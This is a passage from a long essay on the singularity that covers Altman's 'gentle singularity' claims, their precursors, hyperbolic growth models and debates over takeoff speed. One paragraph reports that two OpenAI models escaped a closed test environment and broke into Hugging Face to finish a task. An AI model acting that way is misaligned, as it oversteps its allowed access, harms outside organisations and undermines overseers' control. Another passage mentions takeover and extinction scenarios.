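Five months after *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gave another reason to expect calm. The company thought day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. It recalled that daily life had kept going when machines passed the popular version of the Turing test. But the company described the milestone itself as sudden. It had seemed impossibly distant, then "all of a sudden" it was close, and then all of a sudden it had passed.

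Inertia explains this better than the shape of a curve does, and More had relied on something like it in 1998. OpenAI called the gap between what AI can do and what most people use it for "immense". People who feel little change because they have hardly used AI are in the position of Benford's bystanders. Inertia is also a less comforting explanation, because the change might arrive all at once if these people or their employers caught up quickly.

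The company did not promise that this would go well, and it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. It asked whether the whole field should slow down. It distinguished a future in which AI spreads like the printing press or the internet, leaving society time to adapt, from one in which superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything before it. It said people should not expect ordinary regulation to do much in the faster future. In his essay, Altman had described the faster future but expected people to adapt as they would in the slower one.

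Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, drew a comparison with electricity, pointing out that when power lines reached rural American towns in the 1920s, they did not transform every household overnight. That is true of the country as a whole, but in any one house the change came on the evening when somebody first switched on a light. A transition can therefore be sudden for each family even though national figures would show only a slow change.

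At the release of a new model in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and that they should expect extremely significant improvements in the medium term (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). In J. Maxwell Legg's picture of the hunt, the riders near the front felt the speed most, but Pachocki's remark suggests that someone who knows what is coming may find the present slow by comparison.

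### Resemblance and influence

*The Gentle Singularity* names no earlier writer, yet nearly every part of it has a history.

| In Altman's essay | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind | Philip Winston's drawings, added to Kelly's 2006 essay |
| "From a relativistic perspective", the singularity happens bit by bit | Moravec's remark to Vinge in 1982; Chislenko's and Lorrey's horizons in 1998 |
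| The merge happens slowly | Kurzweil's merger with machines during the 2030s |
| The singularity is gentle | Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" (1989); Vinge on the Metaman scenario in 1998 |
| Wonders become routine | Vinge in 1993, on radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster |
| Intelligence will be "too cheap to meter" | A slogan of nuclear power's enthusiasts in the 1950s |

None of these resemblances proves that Altman had read the earlier author. Anyone who draws an exponential curve on two different scales can discover the axis effect. Scholars who compare manuscripts look for shared mistakes as evidence of copying, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same one independently. Kelly made a distinctive mistake when he wrote that the slope becomes infinite wherever the chart ends. Altman didn't repeat it and wrote only that the curve "looks vertical", much as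 Kurzweil had in 2005.

The observer's point of view is nearly as easy to reach independently. An undated blog post, *The event horizon is near*, draws it from physics, noting that the horizon always appears further down to someone falling into a black hole. Vinge used "gentle" in 1998, but it is an ordinary word, and Altman could easily have chosen it on his own.

The idea of the merge has the clearest line of descent. Kurzweil had talked of merging with machines for years, and in an interview with Qualcomm (2012) he said that people would merge with intelligent machines and already "are merging". When Altman said the same in 2017, he called it a popular topic and mentioned its older name, so he plainly knew the discussion that Kurzweil had done much to spread. This is evidence of a shared conversation, but it doesn't show which books Altman had read. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims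 AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him recalling in July 2026 that he and his colleagues used to talk about the singularity "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way".

Kurzweil promised a smooth change only to people who merged with the technology. Altman dropped that condition. In his version, many people live much as before and "at least some" decide to plug in, yet the singularity is supposed to be manageable for everybody.

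David Brin, a science-fiction writer and one of Hanson's thirteen commenters, had already cited the slogan about metering in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), as one of a long series of hopes that bright people have placed in a technology. Brin still thought a singularity highly likely, partly because he found the alternative too awful to accept.

### An assurance from the builder

Altman added the assurance that people would manage. Vinge hoped for a slow transition but could do nothing to bring one about, whereas Altman, as head of OpenAI, has some influence over the pace. When he forecasts a gentle singularity, he is partly stating an intention. His essay ends with a wish: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

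Altman also has a commercial interest in public acceptance of AI. James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, read the essay as serious but also meant to persuade. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had recently warned of 20 percent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. Pethokoukis thought Altman made radical change easier to accept by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental.

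Altman has an interest in the idea of a gentle singularity, but he could still be right. Pethokoukis was sympathetic to the idea, since important technologies have usually taken a while to raise productivity after leaving the laboratory. He was less convinced by the dates. In 2025 he saw no sign of so short a timeline in broad economic data, business adoption or financial markets, apart from heavy investment and what chief executives were saying. Altman's dates are also hard to reconcile with his reason for expecting gentleness. If the singularity will be gentle because technology spreads slowly, his forecasts for the 2030s are probably too early. For those forecasts to be right, technology would have to spread much faster than it used to, and its past slowness would then be no reason to expect a gentle singularity.

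Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to the essay passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He called the ordinariness of 2025 the calm before the storm, and argued that the world would look weird only once somebody had built superintelligence, not while they were only close to building it. He also doubted that people had got used to AI. He thought they were busy, so they took a few easy benefits and ignored the rest. He added that people had families and lakes in 1000 BCE, so predicting that they will still enjoy them in the 2030s is little more than predicting that they will be alive.

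He objected mainly to the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. They cannot adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to survive, or to a sufficiently more capable competitor. After earlier inventions, people found new work because they were still the most capable agents around. Superintelligent machines could do the new work too.

Mowshowitz didn't expect a merge either, writing, "There's nothing to manage, your services are no longer required." In chess, after machines overtook people, a person and a machine together could still beat a machine alone for a brief period, but then the person no longer added anything. If research went the same way, people would take part in the singularity for a while and then watch it.

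Most of this doesn't refute the perception claim. Mowshowitz grants that people get used to weird things remarkably quickly, and someone whose work is no longer needed might live quietly, at least at first. His criticism of the manageability claim is much stronger. Altman's main evidence for that claim is that people have adapted before, but they have never had to adapt to a competitor more intelligent than they are. The chess comparison is weaker because the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas in medicine or politics people also decide what counts as success, and they might keep that role for longer.

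The best defence of Altman is that his claim was conditional. He wrote that some things would "go really wrong", although Ars Technica took his thesis to be that AI is all upside. His plan begins with solving the alignment problem, by which he meant robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. If researchers did that, and superintelligence were then cheap and widely available, people would have superintelligent help with whatever came next. No earlier generation had such help, so people might be able to adapt better than they have in the past. Mowshowitz accepts a version of this, writing that people can muddle through if they are still alive and in control in a much richer world.

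But he also complains that the plan amounts to "solve alignment", with no explanation of how. Nobody has solved it yet. Readers who learn that the singularity will "probably" feel manageable may not realise how much of the uncertainty lies in that step, or that the worst case is human extinction.

### Past it, in it and on the eve of it

In 2026 Altman went from saying the singularity had arrived to saying it was close. He had already said in June 2025 that humanity was "past the event horizon". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in December he told another podcast "we are on the eve of the singularity".

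The July remark came out a few days after OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. They had reached the open internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, in search of material that would help them complete the test. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, replied to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity". Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, disagreed. He said a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. These models had been trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

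Loose use of the word "singularity" is enough to explain why Altman has placed it behind us, around us and just ahead. As Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Economists would date hyperinflations just as erratically without one. Altman's remarks don't fit Kelly's claim that the singularity would look near from every point on the curve, because Kelly would expect people to call it near every time. Altman's move from "in" to "on the eve" looks more like Lorrey's horizon, which retreats as people approach. But it would be evidence for Lorrey's view only if Altman had kept to one definition and found that the world did not yet meet it, and nothing in his remarks suggests he did.

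Two of the three phrases are consistent if read as physics. An object falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity, so humanity could have been past the horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in 2026. But by December Altman wanted people to hold back, which doesn't fit the physics, because nothing inside the horizon can stop before it reaches the centre.

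On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day, and said Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

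A week later, Altman explained his reasons on the December podcast. He said his confidence was "not super-high" that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, would go well for people. Sanders reports that he wanted a limit so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", which turns the prediction horizon into a policy. Altman no longer trusted people to keep pace with the technology without a rule, but like Lorrey he hoped their abilities would grow along with it, and he said the limit need not last for ever because people will get smarter.

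That is a considerable change from the essay. If people can manage the singularity only when companies and governments agree on limits and keep to them, a smooth curve does not make it manageable. Altman even asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?", and wondered what day-to-day life would be like, a question he had answered in 2025.

He was still optimistic about the outcome. In twenty or thirty years, he said, people would not believe how bad life had been in 2026. He added that AI would push prices down so far that GDP, one of the most common measures of progress, might fall while the quality of life rose a great deal. Damien Sullivan had made a darker joke along these lines in 1998. Both examples show that a smooth economic series may have little to do with people's lives.

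### Jack Clark returns to Vinge

Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, has given the opposite account of how the change will feel. He gave a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, and published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He named Vinge and quoted the 1993 essay's description of a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He then told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. He said it would feel "confusing and disorienting", and would bring great wealth and potentially great peril.

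Clark noted that for half a century most countries had employed more and more researchers and got less from each, because new ideas were becoming harder to find. Hanson had raised the same difficulty against Vinge. Clark replied that machines were now doing part of the work. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. AI systems had contributed central insights to solutions of old mathematical problems, helped biologists design viruses from scratch, and begun to operate laboratory equipment. The mathematical results are stronger evidence than the increase in code, which may include plenty that nobody needed and does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

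He mainly stressed that one underlying technology was behind all these examples. Progress in writing software had also made the AI systems better at attacking it. This matters for the continuity claim because Kurzweil's totals are smooth only when they combine many separate projects, whereas fields that share a single model will tend to speed up together whenever somebody improves it.

Clark forecasts confusion and Altman forecasts calm, but both use the image of the event horizon, and both have said that the singularity has arrived. Like Altman, Clark works for a company that builds the technology, and he acknowledged that he was both describing events and helping to cause them. Neither man cites research on how people experience rapid change, so Clark's forecast is no better supported than Altman's.

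Clark and Altman may have had different people in mind. Clark was addressing officials who forecast growth and employment years ahead, and whose models would fail first. Altman was thinking mostly of people who use a new tool, marvel at it for a week and then want a better one. An official could lose all confidence in her forecasts in the same year that her life at home changed very little.

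## Does the growth curve have a special moment of its own?

Kevin Kelly argued that no point on the curve can be the singularity, because every point looks like every other. This is true of exponential growth, but a quantity can also grow so much faster that its formula reaches infinity at a specific date. Whether the curve has a special moment therefore depends on how strongly progress speeds up further progress. Kurzweil had worked through both cases by 2002. The best-known attempt to estimate such a date from real data gave a Friday in November 2026.

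### How a formula can contain a date

Let x be some measure of progress, such as the size of an economy, and let dx/dt be the speed at which it grows. In these terms, exponential growth is

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀e^(kt).

Here x₀ is the starting size, k is the growth rate and e is about 2.72. The doubling time is 0.69/k years, and nothing in the formula distinguishes one date from another.

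Now suppose that a larger economy also grows by a larger percentage, perhaps because it supports more inventors. In the simplest case the growth rate is kx instead of k:

dx/dt = kx².

To solve this, divide both sides by x² and integrate. The result is 1/x = k(t* − t), where t* is a constant that depends on the starting size, and so

x = 1/(k(t* − t)).

As t approaches t*, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and x becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth because the curve is a hyperbola. It is the standard example of a finite-time singularity. The growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes half the remaining time.

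| Years left before t* | Size | Growth rate per year | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 50 years |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 25 years |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 5 years |
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 6 months |

If growth had stayed at 1 percent, the same quantity would have reached only 2.7 after 99 years.

Someone who knows she is on a hyperbola can use the current growth rate to work out how long remains until t*. If growth is 4 percent a year, she has 25 years left. Nobody can do this on an exponential, because its growth rate is the same at every date. The strong no-marker claim is therefore false for hyperbolic growth, but the continuity claim is still true because the curve has no jump before t*.

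Any exponent of x above 1, not just 2, leads to infinity at a definite date. If growth is now 2 percent a year, the date is 50 years away with x², 500 years away with x^1.1 and 5,000 years away with x^1.01. For many lifetimes, nobody could tell growth with an exponent of 1.01 from an ordinary exponential.

### Kurzweil's equations and Moravec's

In his 2002 conversation with More, Kurzweil set out the equations behind his smooth curve. He assumed that the computing power a given sum of money buys (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so both quantities grow exponentially.

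Kurzweil's data showed faster than exponential growth. By his count, computing power (V) had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002. To account for this, he added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge then accumulates in proportion to N times V, which produces a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. (The formula he printed for this case contains an error, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.) V is still finite at every date.

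Kurzweil had shown his formulas to Hans Moravec, who replied in February 1999 that V = W was too pessimistic because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. A better sorting method may halve the computation a job needs, a better chip layout may double the computation from the same number of gates, and a better circuit may double the number of gates in the same space. Ten such innovations would raise computing power about a thousandfold. Moravec therefore proposed V = e^W, in which computing power grows exponentially with knowledge.

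If knowledge still accumulates at speed V, then V = 1/(t* − t), the same hyperbola as before. Kurzweil noted that for a while someone might mistake this curve for an exponential. The result is odd for Moravec, who had told Vinge that he meant to ride a smooth curve, because the hyperbola is smooth up to t* but ends at that definite time.

The two men agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Some new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing store of knowledge takes computing power. They looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce an infinity. Moravec found that V = W² was enough. He was surprised that the threshold lay between W and W², where he had expected tame behaviour. Any exponent above 1 is enough.

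Kurzweil then noticed how close his model was to the threshold. If spending on computers grows with knowledge, total computing power is W times W, and the formula reaches infinity. He concluded that the difference between a wall and a surge "results from a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". The assumptions differ on whether spending on computers depends on the date or on the computers' quality. If revenue from better computers pays for more computers, spending depends on quality, at least until the computer industry has absorbed most of the economy. Kurzweil chose the surge because he found the alternative hard to imagine, and assumed that the formulas would stop just short of infinity. His choice may be sensible, but neither his equations nor his data required it.

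### Friday, 13 November 2026

Four decades earlier, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist who studied feedback and self-regulation, had fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the human population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, began with the usual theory of populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly has fewer surviving offspring as the bottle fills, and the population levels off. But people can communicate and cooperate. *Doomsday* suggested that humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature, and that this player becomes stronger as the population grows. If so, the growth rate should rise with the population.

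They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola above. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent, which is a remarkably good fit for a formula with three adjustable numbers and two thousand years of history.

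The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population scientist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. According to von Foerster's paper, which continued the joke in its text, the pessimists were wrong to expect famine because our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

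Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Kelly imagined that Benjamin Franklin, drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1800, would have placed the singularity in 1800. By contrast, forecasters in different centuries who use a hyperbola converge on the same distant year, so the date doesn't depend on when they draw the curve.

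The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still found it above the prediction in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

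But the growth rate had started to fall long before that. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts the peak in 1963, at more than 2 percent a year, and the rate has since more than halved. The formula implied only about 1.6 percent for 1963, so the population was growing faster than predicted just as its acceleration ended. The lead this gave it over the formula took thirty years to disappear, and during that time anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the predicted explosion was still on schedule.

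The growth rate also shows that the implied date has moved later. On a pure hyperbola, growth above 2 percent in 1963 would have put doomsday fewer than 50 years away, before 2013. In 2026 the population is growing by 0.83 percent, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), and the same calculation gives a date in the 2140s. The date recedes as growth slows, much as Michael Lorrey expected of the singularity. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) instead projects that the population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092 and then decline.

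Cohen says the equation failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a fair criticism of the equation but not of the paper, which ended by calling for people to have fewer children. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and calculated that the average family would need just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that extending a fixed model into the future is hopeless when the people in it can react.

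Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe the change with one equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population. When K is positive, growth speeds up as the population rises, and the population reaches infinity at a finite date. When K is zero, growth is exponential, and when K is negative, growth slows. They find that K fell from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970, possibly because people were getting more education. The equation covers many kinds of growth only because the two physicists change K to fit the historical record, so it describes the turn around 1970 well but could not have predicted it.

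### World output since 10,000 BCE

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, reads the same history as a singularity that was cancelled. More people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s and broke the loop. On this reading, AI could restart the loop without population growth, because money would buy machine researchers, whose discoveries would make more money.

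In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman looked for the loop in production instead of population. He assembled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series rises from $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion. The early figures are educated guesses. Because plagues, wars and inventions arrive unpredictably, he added random shocks to the growth equation, fitted it to the data and ran it forward thousands of times.

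Almost every simulated future reached infinity, although he had hoped that randomness would make this merely possible. The median date was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. This is close to Kurzweil's 2045 but doesn't confirm it, since Kurzweil's year depends on the threshold he chose.

When Roodman started the simulations in 10,000 BCE, the median date of the explosion was 1527. In one run the economy exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not by 5000 CE. So even if the equation is right, chance can move the special moment by thousands of years. The range around 2047 is narrow because those simulations started so close to that date.

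Roodman also tested whether the equation could have predicted each stage of history from the stages before. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of his simulations, and it was unexpectedly high again in 1870 and 1913. The industrial revolution therefore looks like a real break from the earlier trend. All four readings since 1990 were unexpectedly low. To stay on the fitted curve, world output would have to reach $500 trillion in 2037, growing an average of about 11 percent a year from 2019, compared with the usual rate of about 3 percent.

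The slowdown since 1990 resembles the one that ended von Foerster's hyperbola, though Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of invention. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, shows that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that people can use up. An explosion may then turn into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy tends in the long run towards instability rather than the steady growth that rich countries have known for a century.

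### Whether such growth can last

Ed Felten wrote in a Princeton CITP post that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, in which the rate of improvement becomes infinite. He added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of it had grown faster than exponentially. Annual population growth rose from 0.001 percent to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Simple economic models in which people produce ideas and ideas support more people predict this pattern. Christiano accepted that growth rates must eventually stop rising, but asked whether they could first reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity.

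Christiano has the stronger argument about history, and Roodman adds that his own equation is a special case of growth models that economists teach to students. Felten is right about infinity. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so a formula that gives infinite output at t* must fail before then. The event that people actually live through is whatever makes the formula fail. For population, that event was the fall in birth rates, which came some sixty years before the formula's date.

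The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more thorough case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that machines may reach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He uses von Foerster's curve as a warning that rapid growth often slows down. To show how much the hypothesis requires, he uses a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

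One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, as Hanson had argued in 1998. He notes that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers' research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and they kept Moore's law going by spending enormously more on it. Another reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He also cites physical limits, such as transistors only about ten atoms wide, and the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

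In the equations above, harder ideas and bottlenecks both lower the exponent, and if it falls to 1 or less, the special date disappears. But it doesn't have to fall that far immediately, so Thorstad's argument is stronger against infinite growth than against a few years of very fast growth. He allows that research can speed up in its early stages, and a tenfold or hundredfold acceleration that later levels off would still be the largest change anyone had lived through.

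His last reason has held up less well. He pointed out that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures, and he challenged his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. They can now cite one from METR, an organisation that tests AI models: the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024.

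Hyperbolic growth requires a shrinking doubling time, but a single drop in doubling time could also occur if a slow exponential gave way to a faster one. Even if this measure reached infinity, it would mean only that the models could succeed half the time at software tasks of any length, not that they had produced an infinite amount of anything.

### A slow takeoff that isn't slow

None of this shows whether a person could keep up, because a continuous curve can still be very steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The researcher Tom Davidson had modelled a gradual transition in which machines take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, by economic value, to all of them, and become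 significantly superhuman within another year.

People who write about AI have therefore tried to define "slow" numerically. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. He argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of a thing than the thing itself. He expected that a somewhat less capable machine would already have transformed the world before anyone built an extremely capable one.

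| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

China grew by about 10 percent a year in its fastest decades. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the whole world would grow nearly twice as fast for four years, and later double its output in a single year. Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts sets beside Christiano's, uses "slow" only for transitions that take decades or centuries. Christiano's slow takeoff would probably count as "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, a category for transitions that take months or years.

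Even a finite-time singularity counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time left, so a four-year doubling begins eight years before t* and ends four years before it, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before t*. Had the population followed von Foerster's formula to the end, it would have doubled between late 2018 and late 2022, doubled again between late 2024 and late 2025, and become infinite in November 2026.

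The definition can also be met at the last minute. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the website LessWrong, imagines an economy in which the output of AI triples every year and adds to what people produce. The table shows this example with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
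| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Between the first year and the fifth, the total almost doubles, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. But two-thirds of that increase comes in the fifth year, and in the second nobody would find the figures remarkable. AI output triples steadily throughout, with no bend in its curve, while the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year within four years. A takeoff can therefore be slow by this definition without giving people many years of visible warning.

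### From the 2008 debate to 2026

Christiano inherited his side of the argument from Robin Hanson. In 2008, on a blog they both wrote for, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one machine could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single project might do this in weeks or less. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and to spread, so no project would get far ahead. Both expected growth to accelerate enormously, but they disagreed mainly about whether everyone would accelerate together.

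Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains running on computers. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says this now looks less likely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. It describes Christiano as now carrying the "gradualist torch", though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

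Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question directly in September 2021. As *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises it, Christiano expected the world to look "pretty crazy" before machines matched people at everything, with several years of wild economic growth already behind it. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt phase change, and he rejected economic growth as the way to measure it. In his main scenario, growth stays around 5 percent a year until a superintelligence kills everyone, without ever reaching 30 percent or 3,000 percent. If he is right, people could track economic output and get no warning of the change.

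By December 2026 world output had not doubled in either four years or one, so Christiano's test remained open. There was more evidence of acceleration in AI. Williams cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In 1998 Hanson could fairly object that faster computers had not sped up Moore's law, but by 2026, at one company at least, the loop he and Yudkowsky had argued about, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, was having a measurable effect. One near-doubling of the pace doesn't establish how strong the loop is, because it could still weaken as ideas become harder to find.

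Williams, a philosopher who sympathises with the sceptics, thinks their best arguments now concern speed and scale. In Williams's view, they can reasonably expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence more uneven and its effects more gradual than enthusiasts predict, but they can no longer reasonably deny the direction of change. This brings the sceptics close to More's 1998 idea of a surge, except that they expect to be alive in the years they are arguing about.

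Christiano's middle position has also become harder to hold as time has passed. World output was still growing at about its usual pace in 2026, and a four-year doubling that began that December would end in December 2030. Someone who expects machines to double world output within a single year before then can hardly also expect a slow takeoff, even if the machines themselves improve smoothly.

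## Who counts as inside: faster minds, merged minds and bystanders

Whether growth becomes infinite at a definite date depends on whose clock measures it. People who keep thinking at their present speed could not live through such a date without noticing. But if the minds doing the research speed up as the technology improves, they may experience the same growth as an ordinary exponential with no special date. Vinge and Moravec could therefore both have been right, since Vinge described the break "from the human point of view", while Moravec meant to keep pace with the growth.

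### Four years on one clock, for ever on the other

On 16 November 1996, Yudkowsky replied on the Extropians list to an early version of Hanson's objection that intelligence gets harder to improve. He argued that faster computers would be enough. Computer power doubled every two years, so he assumed it would double every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experienced them. He concluded that once computers could do the research as well as people, their power would reach infinity in four years.

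Because the researchers run on the computers they improve, each doubling takes half as much clock time as the last, and the intervals of 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years add up to four years.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Clock time it took | Clock time since the start | Researchers' own time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
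| 3rd | 8 | 6 months | 3½ years | 6 years |
| 10th | 1,024 | 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 20 years |
| 20th | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | 40 years |

A researcher whose mind is thirty years old at the start is seventy by the last row. Throughout her career, computers have doubled in speed every two years as she experiences them, just as they did for engineers in the 1990s. The rest of her future, however long it lasts for her, fits into the two minutes left on the outside clock.

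The same result follows from the equation for a finite-time singularity. Let x be the speed of thought, with 1 for an ordinary human, let t be clock time and let T be subjective time. A mind running at speed x lives through x years of its own time in each clock year, so dT/dt = x. If dx/dt = kx², then

dx/dT = (dx/dt) / (dT/dt) = kx² / x = kx.

This is ordinary exponential growth, x = x₀e^(kT). On the outside clock x becomes infinite at t*, but T also grows without limit as t approaches t*, so no insider ever arrives there. (If speed rises continuously instead of jumping every two years, t* comes after 2.9 years instead of four.)

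Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, extended the idea to a whole economy running on the chips it produces, so that its robots, sensors and customers all speed up together. If chip progress stopped for ten subjective years while everyone inside thought a thousand times faster than people do now, outsiders would see a pause of less than four days. He also imagined giving the researchers chips from six doublings ahead. Outsiders would see growth suddenly become 64 times faster, but a citizen would "just see the planets slow down again in the sky". So the perception claim could be true for insiders even when the continuity claim was false.

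Yudkowsky didn't offer this as a forecast. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and in 2008 he described the sped-up economy as not the least bit realistic. He wrote that it avoids the difficult part of the problem by including only faster minds. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it can't do in four years what a human does in one.

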